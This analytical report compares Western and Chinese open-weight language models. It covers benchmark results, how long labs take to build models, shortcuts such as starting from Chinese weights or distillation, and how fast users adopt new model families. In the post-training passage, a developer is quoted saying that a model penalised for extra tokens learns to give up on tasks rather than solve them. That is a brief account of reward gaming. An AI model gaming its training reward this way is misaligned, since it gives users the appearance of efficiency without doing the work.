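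For simpler work, the loss in quality may be close to nothing. In Dong and colleagues' check, Gemma 4 and a Qwen model of similar size extracted nearly the same information from papers. The insurance company in the previous section needs the same kind of extraction. Even large differences on an index of hard scientific and programming tasks are a poor guide to how well models do this work.

Small and mid-size models also seem similarly weak on factual knowledge. On a test that penalises wrong guesses, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than the much smaller Nanbeige. Users are better off giving these models the documents they need than relying on the models' memory. Supplying documents also makes the choice of model matter less.

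### Very large models for coding agents

Amazon (2026) compared seven large open-weight models when it released Ergo. Its figures are percentages or points out of 100.

| Model | Maker | DeepSWE (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (office software) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
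| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Reflection | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and had an interest in Ergo doing well. The exception is AutomationBench-AA, whose scores come from an independent leaderboard. Ergo scored 3.3 points below Kimi and almost 8 above GLM-5.3 there, similar to the results of Amazon's own DeepSWE runs. Ergo's win over Kimi on the private tasks deserves less weight because those tasks come from Amazon's businesses. Amazon kept their data out of Ergo's training, but it may still have trained Ergo for that kind of work.

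On another ranking, the Agent Arena Index, Ergo scores 1,108 points, the highest of any American open model and the fourth highest of all open models, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Inkling 2 Small scores only four points lower and does better in general chat. These results are hard to reconcile with its weak AutomationBench-AA score, so a company choosing between the two models should test both on its own work.

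A company that moved from GLM-5.3 to Ergo would probably gain on every kind of task in the table. One that moved from Kimi K3.1 Pro would lose a little in coding and office work and a lot in science, but it would need far less hardware, since Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and Kimi 2.8 trillion. It would still face licence terms, because Amazon, like Moonshot, wants a share of the revenue when others sell access to its model. Raschka's figures also imply that Ergo beats the original Kimi K3. Closed models had matched Kimi K3's score by late April and reached Ergo's in June. Anyone who was satisfied with the best Chinese open model of the summer now has an adequate Western substitute for most coding work.

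Closed models compete strongly with all of these. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08. A small company that can send its data to OpenAI would currently get better results for a fifth of the price.

### How good Beam is

Reflection presented Beam as an American answer to Chinese open models. In Reflection's own tests, Beam was competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks but behind Kimi K3, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on a command line, Beam scored 80.1 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 had already replaced GLM-5.2 as Z.ai's best model in August.

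Beam does worse in outside tests. On Artificial Analysis's index in October, it scored below Muse Spark Open, which got 39, while Kimi K3 got 44 and GLM-5.3 got 45. Beam is nearly 14 points behind GLM-5.3 on the independent AutomationBench-AA leaderboard and more than 27 points behind it in Amazon's DeepSWE runs. Amazon is a competitor and may not have run Beam with the best settings, but a gap that large is hard to explain by settings alone. These results don't refute Reflection's claim that Beam matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was four months old and that Lambert also ranks below Muse Spark Open.

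Reflection's stronger claim is that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests with a quarter to a third of the computation, though it calls the comparison approximate. Beam has 23 billion active parameters and GLM-5.2 has 40 billion, so each token takes a little over half as much computation. Beam would also have to use roughly half as many tokens to reach the claimed saving. This is plausible because GLM-5.2 is known for using a lot of tokens, and Artificial Analysis's early impression was that Beam is among the most token-efficient open models at its level. But Marshall noticed that Reflection's efficiency chart leaves out DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for cheap models. Beam also had no price on Reflection's own service at release, so customers couldn't yet tell whether using fewer tokens would save them money.

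## How long it takes to build a substitute

A new company with enough money needs about six to eighteen months to build a large open-weight model, although the main training runs take only one or two of those months. A company that already has the staff, chips and software can release a new model about every four months. Public and community projects have mostly built smaller models, which matched Chinese models released seven months to just over a year earlier. A team that starts from Chinese weights can finish within four months, but its model is still partly Chinese.

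### When the clock starts

Build time is counted from a funded decision to build, and for Reflection, the startup behind Beam, the result depends heavily on which date is used for that decision. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked together at Google DeepMind, founded the company in March 2024, 31 months before they released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. But they did not set out to build an open model. When they announced their plans in March 2025, they wanted to build an autonomous coding system, and an investor's announcement that month did not mention openness, according to Turing Post (2026).

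Reflection AI had changed its plan by 9 October 2025, when it announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion, had built software for training very large mixture-of-experts models, and would now make open ones. Antonoglou told Turing Post that Llama 4 had been weak and that the West had no open base model strong enough for the reinforcement learning Reflection wanted to do. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so Reflection probably decided to make open models between April and October. That would mean Beam took 12 to 18 months to build.

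eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* reported that Reflection promised in October 2025 to release a model the following year. Reflection's first targets were for early 2026, but the forecasting firm FutureSearch later wrote that they had "long since slipped". If early 2026 meant by the end of March, Beam was more than six months late. FutureSearch was then too pessimistic, giving Reflection only a 10% chance of releasing the weights by 15 October 2026, and they came out the next day.

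### The stages and how they overlap

Building a model involves raising money, hiring, securing chips, preparing data, pretraining, post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning) and releasing the model. The definition of build time excludes finding initial funding, so a startup or university without that funding must add the months needed to raise it.

A company can hire people and negotiate for chips at the same time. Reflection grew from about 60 people in autumn 2025 to around 230 a year later, according to FutureSearch. It agreed to use training hardware from GMI Cloud (2025) in November 2025 and signed a much larger deal with SpaceX in June 2026. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the SpaceX deal gave Reflection immediate access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reflection unveiled Beam 105 days later. The two main training runs took less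 than eight weeks in total, so both would have fitted into that period. If Reflection used the new chips for them, the wait for hardware was probably the longest part of the build.

Data preparation can also overlap with other work, but starting a later stage too early can leave a model with flaws that are hard to fix. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American startup Arcee settled its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, before it had finished collecting multilingual text. Trinity's tokenizer is therefore inefficient in some languages. Korean text, for example, takes about 37% more tokens than with gpt-oss, which makes it slower and more expensive to process. The team expected a tokenizer trained on the complete data to do better, but a developer can't easily replace a tokenizer after pretraining.

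Pretraining can't start until the team has settled the model's design and most of its data. Developers usually test both on smaller models first. Arcee trained Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion, before Trinity Large, with 400 billion. Even so, its first attempts at the large model were unstable because the component that assigns tokens to experts kept overcorrecting when some experts received too many tokens. The team designed a gentler correction that could shrink towards zero, and the final run then went smoothly.

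Post-training can't begin until the base model is finished, although a team can write the practice problems and build the software for it earlier. Some difficulties appear only during training. Reflection penalised its model, Beam, for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than working. Reflection responded with much more reinforcement learning. It ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, isolated computing environments where the model practises, including those used for experiments and evaluations.

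A team also has to decide when to stop training. Thinking Machines found that the reasoning scores of its Inkling model rose log-linearly over more than 30 million practice attempts, so if tripling the attempts adds two points, adding two more requires tripling them again. Training longer improves the model but gives competitors more time to release a better one.

Release is the shortest stage. Reflection published Beam's weights 11 days after unveiling the model and used the time for final safety tests. Release can take longer, as when OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing.

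### Why the final training run is a poor guide

Constantin reported that Reflection pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 GB300s. The two stages took about 15% of the 372 days between the announcement of the plan and the release of the weights. Subtracting them and the 11 days before release leaves about ten months for hiring, obtaining chips, preparing data, and running experiments.

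The cost of the final training runs also understates the cost of developing a model. The two runs that produced Beam took at most 4.1 million chip-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for reinforcement learning, which would cost at most $56 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Reflection has been paying SpaceX $150 million a month under one contract since July 2026, so the two runs cost less than it pays SpaceX in two weeks. The rest of the money goes to experiments, failed attempts, serving customers and the next model.

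The proportions are similar at Arcee, a much smaller company. It pretrained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 B300 chips, according to The Decoder. That is 1.6 million chip-hours, or about $8 million at the same assumed price. In Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Arcee's technical chief, Lucas Atkins, put the whole effort at $20 million, including salaries, data, storage and four models. The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, likewise calls the well-known $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 misleading about what such a model takes to develop.

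Pretraining may become a still smaller part of the total. The American startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretrained model with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic compared how well the models predict text, not how well they work as agents. If other developers can do the same, a university could afford to pretrain a strong base model, but it would still need people, data and months of post-training.

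### What companies have built

Arcee was the fastest of the new American developers. It had only 30 employees, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*, and Atkins said the four models took six months. Two other companies helped: Prime Intellect, where many of the technical report's authors work, and DatologyAI. Arcee released a preview of Trinity Large in January 2026 and a version trained for step-by-step reasoning in April. Arcee AI's download page, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, reports that the April model scored 88 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5's 80 on one test of airline customer service, but 63 to 71 on software engineering.

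The project also used about half the venture capital Arcee had raised. Atkins said the company did not have "infinite retries". A failed final run might have ended Arcee's attempt, whereas it would have delayed Reflection by a few weeks.

Thinking Machines built Inkling in about nine months, according to The Next Web (2026), and released it in July 2026. That implies a start around October 2025, the month the company launched Tinker, its service for fine-tuning other developers' models (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The company therefore began with engineers and software that a new laboratory would have lacked. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on scientific questions and software engineering. On command-line tasks, it scored higher than Kimi K2.5 but well below GLM-5.2. Thinking Machines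 said that Inkling was not the strongest open model.

The company's second attempt, Inkling-Small, has just over a quarter of Inkling's parameters but equalled or beat it on many tests, because the team had since improved its data and training methods. Inkling 2 Small followed on 5 November, 113 days after the original Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that successors were already in training, so the 113 days don't measure how long the model took to build. Developers with a working pipeline can release models more often by starting one before they finish the last.

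OpenAI and Nvidia had such pipelines from the start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an open-weight model on 31 March 2025, and the company released gpt-oss 127 days later, after two delays. Training the larger version took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's model card, which would have taken about nine days on 10,000 chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, announced its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 and released the smallest model, Nano, at once. Super, with 120 billion parameters, followed in March 2026. Ultra, the largest, was available by July, when Thinking Machines compared Inkling with it.

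### Community and public projects

Ai2 had similar advantages when it built OLMo 3: an existing team, a data pipeline and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, released in March 2025, eight months before OLMo 3. Training the largest reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. Ai2 put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Like the other figures for final runs, this figure leaves out most salaries and many of the experiments.

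In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years ($75 million from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia) to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. The award came three months before OLMo 3, so it can't have paid for most of the work on that model. About $30 million a year is a lot for academic research, but all five years of funding would cover only one month of Reflection's SpaceX contract. A public project of this size can keep producing good models for laboratories, but not models that compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

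Full openness also takes extra work and storage at release. Ai2 (2026) announced in August 2026 that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, more than a thousand times the size of Kimi K3's weights. Other public projects can reuse what Ai2 publishes. For example, researchers at the University of Southern Denmark adapted Ai2's FlexOlmo design for a national project on Danish-language models, and shrank most of the model's parts so that it could run on consumer hardware.

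Switzerland's Apertus took longer. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 and released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Those 21 months are an upper limit for the build time, because the initiative also had other projects and Alps, the national supercomputer it used to train the models, opened only in September 2024. The larger model took about six million chip-hours, more than four times as many as OLMo 3.

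The Swiss team behind Apertus had aims that slowed its work and do little to raise a model's leaderboard rank. It covered more than 1,000 languages and removed text from websites whose owners opted out of AI training, even if the text had been collected before they opted out. A public office that wants a legally cautious model in Romansh may prefer Apertus to a much stronger Chinese model, but a startup building a coding agent would not.

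Marin, a project led by researchers at Stanford, publishes its experiments as they happen, including the ones that fail. It released a model with 8 billion parameters in May 2025 and one with 32 billion that October, both trained on chips that Google provides to researchers. The larger model's error rate spiked repeatedly during training until the team changed part of the model's design midway and continued training. Other academic groups can use that record to avoid the same problem, which could shorten their own builds.

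The early projects of the company Prime Intellect were community efforts. In 2024 it pretrained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips that contributors provided on three continents. The model was far weaker than the best open models of the time. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, started from a Chinese base model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, and the company trained it for two months on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips.

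The table compares all these builds. The last column gives a Chinese model of roughly similar quality and its age when the Western model came out.

| Model | Start | Weights released | Total parameters | Compute or cost | Chinese model roughly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | By March 2025 | August 2025 | 117 billion | 2.1 million H100-hours | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version (2 months) |
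| Trinity Large | About mid-2025 | January 2026, reasoning version in April | 400 billion | $20 million for four models | Kimi K2.5, on some tests (2 months) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | By December 2025 | By July 2026 | About 500 billion | Unknown | Kimi K2.5 (5 months or less) |
| Inkling | About October 2025 | July 2026 | 975 billion | 45 trillion tokens | Kimi K2.5 (5 months) |
| Beam | April to October 2025 | October 2026 | 501 billion | Up to 11.2 million GB300-hours | GLM-5.2, by Reflection's tests (4 months) |
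| OLMo 3 32B | Unknown | November 2025 | 32 billion | $2.75 million | Qwen3 32B, nearly (7 months) |
| Apertus 70B | After December 2023 | September 2025 | 70 billion | About 6 million GH200-hours | Qwen2.5 72B, nearly (12 months) |
| Marin 32B | Unknown | October 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion tokens | Qwen2.5 32B, nearly (13 months) |
| INTELLECT-3 | After July 2025 | November 2025 | 106 billion | 512 H200s for two months | GLM-4.5-Air, its own base (4 months) |

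The matches are approximate because the developers used different tests and often ran them themselves. OLMo 3, Apertus and Marin are also compared with Chinese models of similar size rather than with the best available at the time. But the companies clearly came closer to current Chinese models than the public projects did. The obvious explanation is that the companies had more money, though the public projects also disclosed far more.

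### What the ATOM Project asked for

The ATOM Project's manifesto, published on 4 August 2025, counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models equalled or beat the best American one. It called for at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, focused on open models and equipped with more than 10,000 leading chips. It wanted "frontier open models within 6-12 months, not years", along with related models in many sizes. Interconnects estimated that competitive models would need 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and a team of fifty to a few hundred people.

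Twelve months later, Trinity Large, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling were all available, but none matched the best Chinese models. By December 2026 the United States had in one respect exceeded what the campaign asked for. Reflection had used over 10,000 chips for a single run, each much faster than the H100s in the manifesto, and Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines had also released large open models. In July, Lambert had guessed that one American company would join the top group by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection. Amazon arguably did so with Ergo on 1 December.

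Researchers have gained less. The campaign hoped for training data, code and checkpoints as well as weights, but Turing Post notes that Reflection keeps its complete pretraining data and training pipeline private. The best-known fully open American model, OLMo 3, has 32 billion parameters, far below the scale in the manifesto. The range of small models is also incomplete, and Lambert said in July that he was still trying to persuade Nvidia to make small models in the style of Qwen.

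The manifesto may have had little to do with the progress. Reflection announced its open-model plan only two months after the manifesto, but Antonoglou attributed the plan to the weakness of Llama 4.

### Aiming at a moving target

A team that sets out to match today's best open model will be behind when it finishes. Suppose a team started on 4 November 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and aimed for that model's score of 337 on the index Raschka used. Closed models took 84 days to gain the last 14 points to reach that score, or about five points a month. If the best Chinese open models improve at the same rate, a model that scores 337 will trail them by the following amounts.

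| Build time | Best Chinese open model at release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 357 | 20 points |
| 9 months | 383 | 46 points |
| 12 months | 398 | 61 points |
| 18 months | 428 | 91 points |

After twelve months the gap is more than four times Ergo's 14 points. To finish only three months behind, the team would have to aim for 383 from the start, which is nine months of progress beyond the best open model it could download. The rate comes from a single 84-day period, so the points are only illustrative. But a team that takes twelve months to match today's best model will be twelve months behind however fast the others improve.

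Reflection aimed further ahead than that. It announced its plan in October 2025 and, by its own tests, matched a Chinese model from June 2026. It therefore matched about eight of the twelve months of progress that Chinese developers made during its build, and finished about four months behind them. In July, Brand said new GLM models came out every one or two months, so a team that took twelve months to build a model might see six or more of them released before it finished.

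A model's size is harder to update than its practice problems, because a team has to choose the size before pretraining but can add new problems a few weeks before release. The ATOM Project's range of 200 to 600 billion parameters was sensible in August 2025, and Beam falls inside it, but by the time Beam came out, Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters.

Lambert thinks the main obstacle is lack of experience. He said training models people actually use "takes a lot of institutional expertise", and that American developers were discovering from their internal tests how hard the Chinese models were to beat. If he is right, a new laboratory's first model will usually disappoint, and its second or third will be a better guide to whether it can catch up. Thinking Machines' progress between Inkling and Inkling 2 Small fits that view.

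The standard a substitute must meet rises much more slowly for academic users. In autumn 2026, researchers were still publishing new work on two-year-old Qwen2.5 models. A small Western model twelve months behind on benchmarks could therefore still be useful to them, whereas a company that sells a coding agent would notice the difference within days.

### Starting from Chinese weights

A developer can skip pretraining by taking a Chinese base model and doing only the later training. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 this way from GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai released in July 2025. Prime Intellect spent two months on instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and released INTELLECT-3 four months after GLM-4.5-Air came out. It reported better results in mathematics and coding than Z.ai's finished version of the same model, and it published its training software and practice problems.

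Cursor used the same shortcut for its coding models. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi K2.5 base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Two months later the company released Composer 2.5, still built on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor could evidently improve its product for a while without a newer Chinese model.

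These models do not replace the Chinese supply, because they are built from the Chinese developer's parameters. A ban on Chinese models and their derivatives would cover INTELLECT-3 even though Prime Intellect, an American company, finished it. If the Chinese releases stopped, Prime Intellect would eventually need another base model.

The fewer comparable models Prime Intellect could start from, the more it depends on the Chinese one. In November 2025 there was no obvious Western base model of GLM-4.5-Air's size and quality. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released four months later, has almost the same number of total and active parameters. Prime Intellect could probably repeat its two months of training on that model with the same problems and software, although it couldn't be sure of equally good results. It also has pretraining experience from helping Arcee with Trinity Large. Starting from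 the Chinese base saved perhaps six months and a lot of money on INTELLECT-3, and replacing that base would now take a few months.

### Training on Chinese models' outputs

The other shortcut is distillation. Thinking Machines did its own pretraining for Inkling, then used answers written by Kimi K2.5 and other open models for the first round of instruction tuning. This taught the model roughly how to respond before reinforcement learning began. The company says this step took a small fraction of the post-training computation, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning on problems from other sources.

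The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) dates from February, about four months after Thinking Machines started work on Inkling, so the company can't have planned from the start to use that model. It could presumably have used an older one if Moonshot had kept K2.5 closed.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes this as a serious form of reliance. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other developers to use their models' outputs to train competitors, so an American laboratory that wants a strong teacher model has to use a Chinese one. The essay proposes that American companies sell limited training rights to approved Western developers, with safeguards for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Sequoia has invested in Reflection, which would be an obvious customer for such rights, but the essay's description of the legal problem is accurate.

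A developer without the best teacher model probably loses less than this suggests. Lambert said in July that researchers who replaced an old teacher with a stronger one had often failed to get a better student. A popular open collection of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, an early Alibaba reasoning model. He did not know whether unlimited reasoning examples from Claude would make OLMo smarter. In his view, samples from a strong model can save a few months in a particular field, but they matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. Using a slow, expensive outside model to grade the millions of attempts in that stage would rarely be practical.

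A model distilled in this way depends much less on Chinese models than a derivative does. Inkling contains no Chinese parameters, and Thinking Machines could replace the borrowed examples and repeat the later training without pretraining again. Some of the teacher model's tendencies may carry over, including political ones. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to avoid this, and reports that the AI company Cognition found strong resistance to censorship in its tests. A procurement rule that covered anything developed with the help of Chinese AI might still exclude Inkling.

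Thinking Machines said its next model would not need the help, according to The Next Web. Developers who want a teacher model now have more Western options, including Beam, than they did when Inkling was in training.

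## How long it takes users to switch

Uptake time is the time from the release of a model's weights until a substantial share of its intended users work with it. It has ranged from about a month for customers who rent models to a year and a half for researchers who publish papers. Users switched quickly because the new model was better or came in more useful sizes. They would probably take longer to switch to a Western model that only equals Qwen, unless a ban forced them to.

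A quarter of new projects is a reasonable threshold for "a substantial share". New projects matter most because few people change models halfway through a project. A laboratory that adopts Gemma today may still be publishing Qwen results next year, so a switch appears in counts of new projects long before it appears in counts of all projects.

### What holds users back

Users have to hear about a model before they can switch to it. Brand told Lambert in July that he had used Kimi K3 to look for patterns in Reddit discussions of open models. In that analysis, interest on Reddit usually rose one or two months before downloads rose sharply.

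Users who have fine-tuned a model have to repeat the training on the new one. Researchers also rely on published baselines, the earlier results they compare their own with. If a student wants to show that a new training method beats five older ones, all with published results on a small Qwen model, the student may need to train only with the new method on Qwen but has to run all six on Gemma. Lambert thought it could take several generations of Gemma before researchers found it as convenient as Qwen.

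Software support used to cause delays too. Until about a year ago, developers often released weights before adapting vLLM, so nobody could run the model properly for a while, as Brand recalled on Lambert's (2026) podcast, *Interconnects*. Developers now give partners the weights in advance, and the software is usually ready on release day. Very large models are still slow to spread. Lambert guessed in July that it might take an extra month before people could fine-tune Kimi K3 and use it at scale.

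Beginners tend to use whichever model a tutorial uses, and many people start from a version that someone else has prepared. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of models, is the third-largest source of models that others build on, after Qwen and Google, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Many of its copies are of Qwen models. A new Western model becomes as convenient only once Unsloth or a similar group has published such copies of it.

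Users can't switch to a model family that has no size their hardware can run. Beam and Ergo come only in very large sizes, so a laboratory with two gaming cards can't adopt either. The Qwen3 family, by contrast, includes 66 models, according to Lambert and Brand.

Users also want to know that releases will continue. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next flagship open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, 18 months later. A company that had built its product around Llama got no major improvement from Meta in that time, while Alibaba released Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. New American suppliers have yet to earn users' trust that they will keep releasing models. Some also have licences that make their models harder to start using. Brand complained that Amazon's revenue-sharing terms for Ergo create legal work for every potential customer, for a sum that can hardly matter to Amazon.

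### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Users of open-weight models have changed their default family twice since 2023. Mistral released its 7-billion-parameter model in September 2023, and by December 57% of new derivatives were based on Mistral's models, according to Lambert and Brand. The field was so new that few people had older projects that would have slowed the switch.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success to its range of sizes and a licence they consider permissive.

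Alibaba began publishing Qwen models in August 2023, but they accounted for only 1% of new derivatives in January 2024. Lambert and Brand date the turning point to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. By May 2025, eight months after Qwen2.5 and one month after Qwen3, Qwen's share had settled at 40% or more. It reached 69% in February 2026.

Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, 325.4 million to 323.7 million. That was about a year after Qwen2.5 came out and at least four months after Qwen became the most common base for new derivative models.

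| Kind of use | What happened | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through OpenRouter | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27% of open-model tokens | About 1 month |
| Renting through OpenRouter | DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reached 76% of open-model tokens | About 5 months after R1 |
| Making derivatives | Mistral reached 57% of new ones | 3 months after Mistral 7B |
| Making derivatives | Llama reached 44% of new ones | 4 months after Llama 3 |
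| Making derivatives | Qwen settled at 40% or more of new ones | 8 months after Qwen2.5 |
| Downloading | Qwen passed Llama's cumulative total | About 12 months after Qwen2.5 |
| Publishing papers | Use of models from 2023 peaked | About 18 months |

The token shares cover only the ten most-used open models each month. The last row, from Trišović's study, is a stricter test than the others because a model can be widely used well before its peak. The order still makes sense, since customers who rent a model can often switch almost at once. Someone who makes derivatives usually waits for the next project, and a researcher then needs months to run experiments, write them up and get them through review.

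Dunivin's data show the same delay for Llama. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, but its share of single-family papers didn't peak until 2025. Qwen was well ahead of Llama in papers by the first half of 2026, 16 to 21 months after Qwen2.5 was released. It may have passed Llama earlier, but probably not much earlier, because many of the experiments in 2025's papers were run in 2024.

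Llama's use fell fastest among customers who rent access to models, and it had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. But people, or at least their software, kept downloading it. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Llama gained 152 million downloads, about 25 million a month, while Qwen gained 617 million, about 103 million a month. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the start of 2026, says Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, even though Meta had stopped updating it. By August 2026, none of the Hub's 25 most downloaded models had been published that year, and 13 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire.

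Moving from Qwen to a Western model family would probably take longer than moving from Llama to Qwen did. Qwen's rise coincided with disappointment over Llama 4, and Alibaba shows no sign of a similar lapse in small models. Users have also built far more on Qwen than they ever had on Mistral. Interconnects estimated in January that Qwen's advantage would take a year or more to undo.

If a Western developer released a model family as good as Qwen in the same sizes, customers who rent models might take one to three months to reach the one-quarter threshold. People who fine-tune small models might take six to twelve months, and published research might take 18 to 24 months. These rough estimates are based on the earlier changes, with some allowance for the work people have invested in Qwen.

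### Comparing models of the same size and age

Cumulative counts favour old models and small ones. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, corrects for both. It divides a model's downloads t days after release by the tenth-highest count that models in its size class had reached at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count in size class b. A score above 1 means the model would be in the top ten for its class at that age. Lambert and Brand use seven size classes and calculate scores at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days. They use the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one extremely popular model can multiply a class's average by ten.

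Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The tenth-most-downloaded model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8.

| Model | Size class (parameters) | RAM at 7 days | RAM at 30 days | RAM at 60 days | Downloads at 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 6.5 million |
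| Nemotron 3 Super | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100–250 billion | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 3.2 million |
| GLM-5 | Over 250 billion | 5.9 | 20.2 | 9.1 | 6.6 million |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5 billion | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250 billion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 million |

At 60 days, the American model Nemotron 3 Super had over 60% more downloads than the Qwen model of almost the same size, and gpt-oss-120b, also American, had twice as many. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b still scored 20.3, with 21.5 million downloads. When American developers offered a good model that fits on one data-centre chip, users evidently tried it within weeks, whatever they were using before.

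The scores somewhat overstate both models' popularity, because the models had weak competition. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B had nearly the same number of downloads at 60 days, but gpt-oss-120b scored more than three times as high. Few developers had released popular models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, so a model in that range needed only about a third as many downloads to reach the top ten as one with 1 to 5 billion.

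An early score can also be a poor guide to a model's later adoption. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, and Lambert and Brand call it an underperformer. By 23 May 2026, it had 16 million and ranked fourth among models with over 250 billion parameters on their list of the most downloaded models. Either many users adopted it late, or a few automated systems began downloading it repeatedly. RAM corrects for size and age but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

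Scores from different periods aren't comparable either, because Lambert and Brand update the reference counts every quarter. In September, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, showed 410,000 downloads for GLM-5.3 and a score of 3.4 at seven days. Against the spring reference counts, the same downloads would have scored nearly 7.

### Why gpt-oss is popular on the Hub but rare in papers

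By late May 2026, OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, had 68.3 million downloads, nearly twice as many as any other model with 10 to 50 billion parameters. OpenAI's few open models were getting more downloads a month than all of Mistral's models combined. But in the first half of 2026, gpt-oss accounted for only 0.7% of papers that used one model family and 6.4% of papers that used several.

Llama's monthly downloads over the winter were a little more than twice those of gpt-oss, but Llama appeared in twelve times as many single-family papers. Most of the difference is probably because Llama is older and research use takes time to build after a release. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, so if it follows the same pattern as the models from 2023, its use in research will peak around February 2027.

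But gpt-oss may never become as common in research as its downloads suggest. Even the smaller version is more than twice the size researchers usually choose, and neither version is available in the purely pretrained form that suits studies of training. Its high downloads and few papers are consistent with companies using the model while academics mostly include it in comparisons.

### Nemotron, Inkling and Beam

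Nvidia has kept users after the initial surge of interest. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, scored 1.8 on RAM after 30 days and 4.1 after 90, so it gained on other models in its class. Forlini reported that on 5 October, Nemotron was the sixth most-used open model on OpenRouter and the highest-ranked from the United States. The next American model, gpt-oss, was 19th.

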